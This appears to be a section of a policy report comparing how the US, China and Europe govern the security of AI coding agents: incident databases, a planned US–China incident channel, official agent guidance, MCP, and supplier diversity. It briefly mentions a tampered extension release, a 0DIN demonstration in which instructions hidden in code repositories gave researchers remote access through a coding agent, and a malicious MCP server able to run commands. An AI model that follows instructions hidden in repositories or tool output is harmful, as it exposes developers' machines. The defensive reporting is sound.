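Software from an official-looking source can also be compromised. On October 29, 2026, Cursor disclosed that someone had tampered with two versions of the Claude Code extension in its marketplace, according to CodeReport Global's *Claude Code 2.1.313 Backdoor* (2026). They were available for about 11 hours and may have reached up to 5,000 users. Anthropic's own channels were unaffected, so Cursor, as the marketplace's operator, was the right company to warn users.

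When a foreign supplier refuses to serve people in a country, a national body is the obvious choice to warn them about security risks. The Chinese ministry did so in July, though it also had a political reason to publicise a concealed function in an American product. It is unclear whether it would warn as quickly about an ordinary bug in Claude Code. Anthropic can help by publishing full records of the flaws in its products, even if it doesn't accept Chinese users as customers.

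Moonshot has no complete list of the companies running its open-weight Kimi models and cannot update their copies, so a European company that downloaded one would have to watch for security warnings itself.

### Databases of AI incidents

CVE records describe flaws in products, so they are poorly suited to incidents in which a model damaged a system without any bug in the client. Several organisations therefore collect reports of AI incidents separately.

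The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor that covers coding agents. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a demonstration in which researchers at Mozilla's 0DIN hid instructions in apparently clean code repositories and gained remote access to a developer's machine.

The monitor uses AI to write its entries, which can contain serious errors. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude Code Accused of Covertly Identifying China-Linked Users* summarises the hidden check correctly but classifies it as an incident that caused actual harm, on the grounds that a boss's use of AI projections had damaged employees' mental health. That reason evidently belongs to another case. A count of incidents by severity would therefore wrongly include the hidden check among those that caused harm. The monitor is useful for finding news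 reports, but not yet for comparing suppliers.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities and threats with one another. No Chinese company belongs to the forum. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. This duty covers severe harm, such as deaths or the disruption of critical infrastructure, so a stolen codebase would not necessarily count.

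### The planned US–China channel

The United States and China agreed in 2026 to create a channel for AI incidents, but by early December there was no public sign that it was working.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on September 20 that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*). After Xi Jinping visited Washington later that week, both governments announced a channel and a further exchange in November (Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). The White House said the channel was for "SI incidents", meaning super intelligence, while China said it was for "AI incidents", according to statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

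As of November 17, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or how the other side should respond to an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). Xi and Trump met again two days later in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks, but does not mention the channel.

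The existing hotlines would be a weak substitute. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* notes that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the 1999 bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade and the 2001 collision of two military aircraft, and that one military line needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call. A hijacked coding agent can publish malicious software and infect other machines within an hour.

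It is also uncertain whether a coding agent incident would qualify. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (Gomez and Machado, 2026) proposes thresholds for incidents that require several countries to contain them or respond together. An agent that spread malicious packages through a public registry might meet these thresholds, but the hidden check in Claude Code would not, because Anthropic could remove it on its own.

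Even a serious case might not reach the right office. In earlier US–China talks on AI, the Chinese industry ministry was only a supporting agency, and the White House and the State Department led the American side (Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*). The two governments would need to connect the diplomats who staff the line with the people who run the vulnerability databases.

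### Official guidance on agents

Governments agree much more about how to run an agent safely than about whose agent to allow. The table compares advice from three groups of authorities:

- The cyber security agencies of the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in spring 2026.
- China's NVDB issued a list of things to do and avoid when using OpenClaw, the open-source agent, in March 2026.
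- Germany's BSI and France's ANSSI, the two countries' cyber security agencies, published joint papers on coding assistants in 2024 and on secure agents in 2025. They are not EU law, but they are more specific about agents than EU law is.

| Control | US and allies | China | Germany and France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Give the agent only the access it needs | Give the minimum for the task, and do not use an administrator account | Give the least access possible, and check it repeatedly |
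| Isolation | Limit how far a failure can spread | Prefer a container or virtual machine | Run the agent in a sandbox |
| Human approval | Require it for high-impact actions | Require it for steps such as deleting files or sending data | Keep people in charge of critical decisions |
| Logging | Record what the agent does so that people can review it | Turn on detailed logs | Monitor the system continuously |
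| Supplier checks | Vet outside tools and components | Use official versions, and inspect add-ons before installing them | Assess the provider and any third parties before adoption |

The recommendations overlap on all five controls. A bank in Shanghai and one in Frankfurt could satisfy both sets of advice with almost the same configuration. They differ mainly on supplier checks. The Chinese list concentrates on the software, while the Franco-German advice also covers whether the company behind it is trustworthy, which a government can easily turn into a test of nationality.

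Formal standards are less developed. CAISI began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support industry standards, open protocols and research on agents' security and identity. NIST's standards are usually voluntary, although government contracts can make them binding.

China's national standard for the security of generative AI services, GB/T 45654, took effect in November 2025. It mainly covers training data, models and harmful content, with much less on the commands an agent runs. The EU AI Act's rules on human oversight and record-keeping for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027, and ordinary programming is not on the high-risk list.

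### Protocols that Chinese and American tools share

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format for connecting an agent to outside tools, such as a database or a bug tracker. The client requests a list of tools from an MCP server, which returns their names, descriptions and required inputs. When the model calls a tool, the client sends the request to the server and passes the result back to the model. Developers can write one connection and use it with many agents.

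Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 and transferred it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation in December 2025. Alibaba's Qoder and ByteDance's Trae both support it. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai also accept requests in Anthropic's API format, so developers can run the Claude Code client with Chinese models.

A flaw in software for a shared protocol can affect users on both sides of the political divide. In July 2025 the security company JFrog reported a severe flaw in mcp-remote, a widely used program for connecting clients to MCP servers. A malicious server could run commands on any machine that connected to it through the program, regardless of which country the agent came from. Shared technology also makes a shared record of vulnerabilities more useful. In April 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance's AI foundation gained the right to assign CVE numbers,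 and its scope explicitly includes MCP servers (Dumbris (2026), in *CSAI Is Now Issuing CVEs for MCP Servers*).

### Whether the two sides are diverging

Chinese and American coding agents are becoming more alike as products. They use the same protocol and increasingly interchangeable models, and both Cursor and Trae are based on Microsoft's VS Code editor. A Chinese developer who moves from Claude Code to Qoder can keep many connections to outside tools.

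Rules are diverging, mostly over who may use a product and who must be told about its flaws. International forums have not resolved these differences. Brookings (2026) saw a widening divide between the United States and China in that summer's series of AI summits. In Shenzhen in November, Trump opposed global AI rules while Xi urged coordination on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Because the technical guides agree with each other, this divergence is less harmful than it looks, but a shared configuration doesn't help a company that is not allowed to use the tool.

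There is much less evidence about what companies and developers do in practice. Chinese programmers have kept using Claude, American companies use Chinese models, and researchers in both countries read the same public posts. But Alibaba's staff now have to report problems to a different supplier, and China's rule keeps some unfixed flaws from foreign researchers. Practice probably differs less between the two countries than the rules do, but a long series of enforced bans could change that.

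### The argument from diversity

Some separation may be good for security. If every company used the same coding agent, one bad update could hit all of them at once. Dan Geer and six other security experts made this argument about Microsoft's dominance in *CyberInsecurity* (2003). In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, but China largely escaped because few organisations there used the product.

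Suppose each agent has an independent 10% chance of a disastrous flaw in a given year. If all companies use one agent, there is a 10% chance that all of them are hit. If they divide equally among four agents, the chance that all are hit falls to 0.01% (0.1⁴), but the chance that at least a quarter of them are hit rises to about 34% (1 − 0.9⁴). The average number of companies hit each year is the same in both cases.

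Variety therefore helps only if one large disaster is worse than several small ones of the same total size. It often is, since investigators and repair teams can't be everywhere. If damage grew with the square of the share of companies affected, variety would cut expected damage by about two thirds, from 0.1 to 0.0325 on a scale where 1 is the damage if every company is hit.

Within a single company, by contrast, letting developers use all four agents on the same code creates a 34% chance that at least one of them exposes it, compared with 10% if the company allows only one. A second agent is useful as a backup, but it should have no access to the code until the first is unavailable.

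Agents from different vendors can also fail together if they use the same MCP component or base model. National bans reduce dependence on one global supplier, but they can concentrate users on a domestic one. If most Chinese companies replace Claude Code with Qoder, a flaw in Qoder could expose much of the country's commercial software at once.
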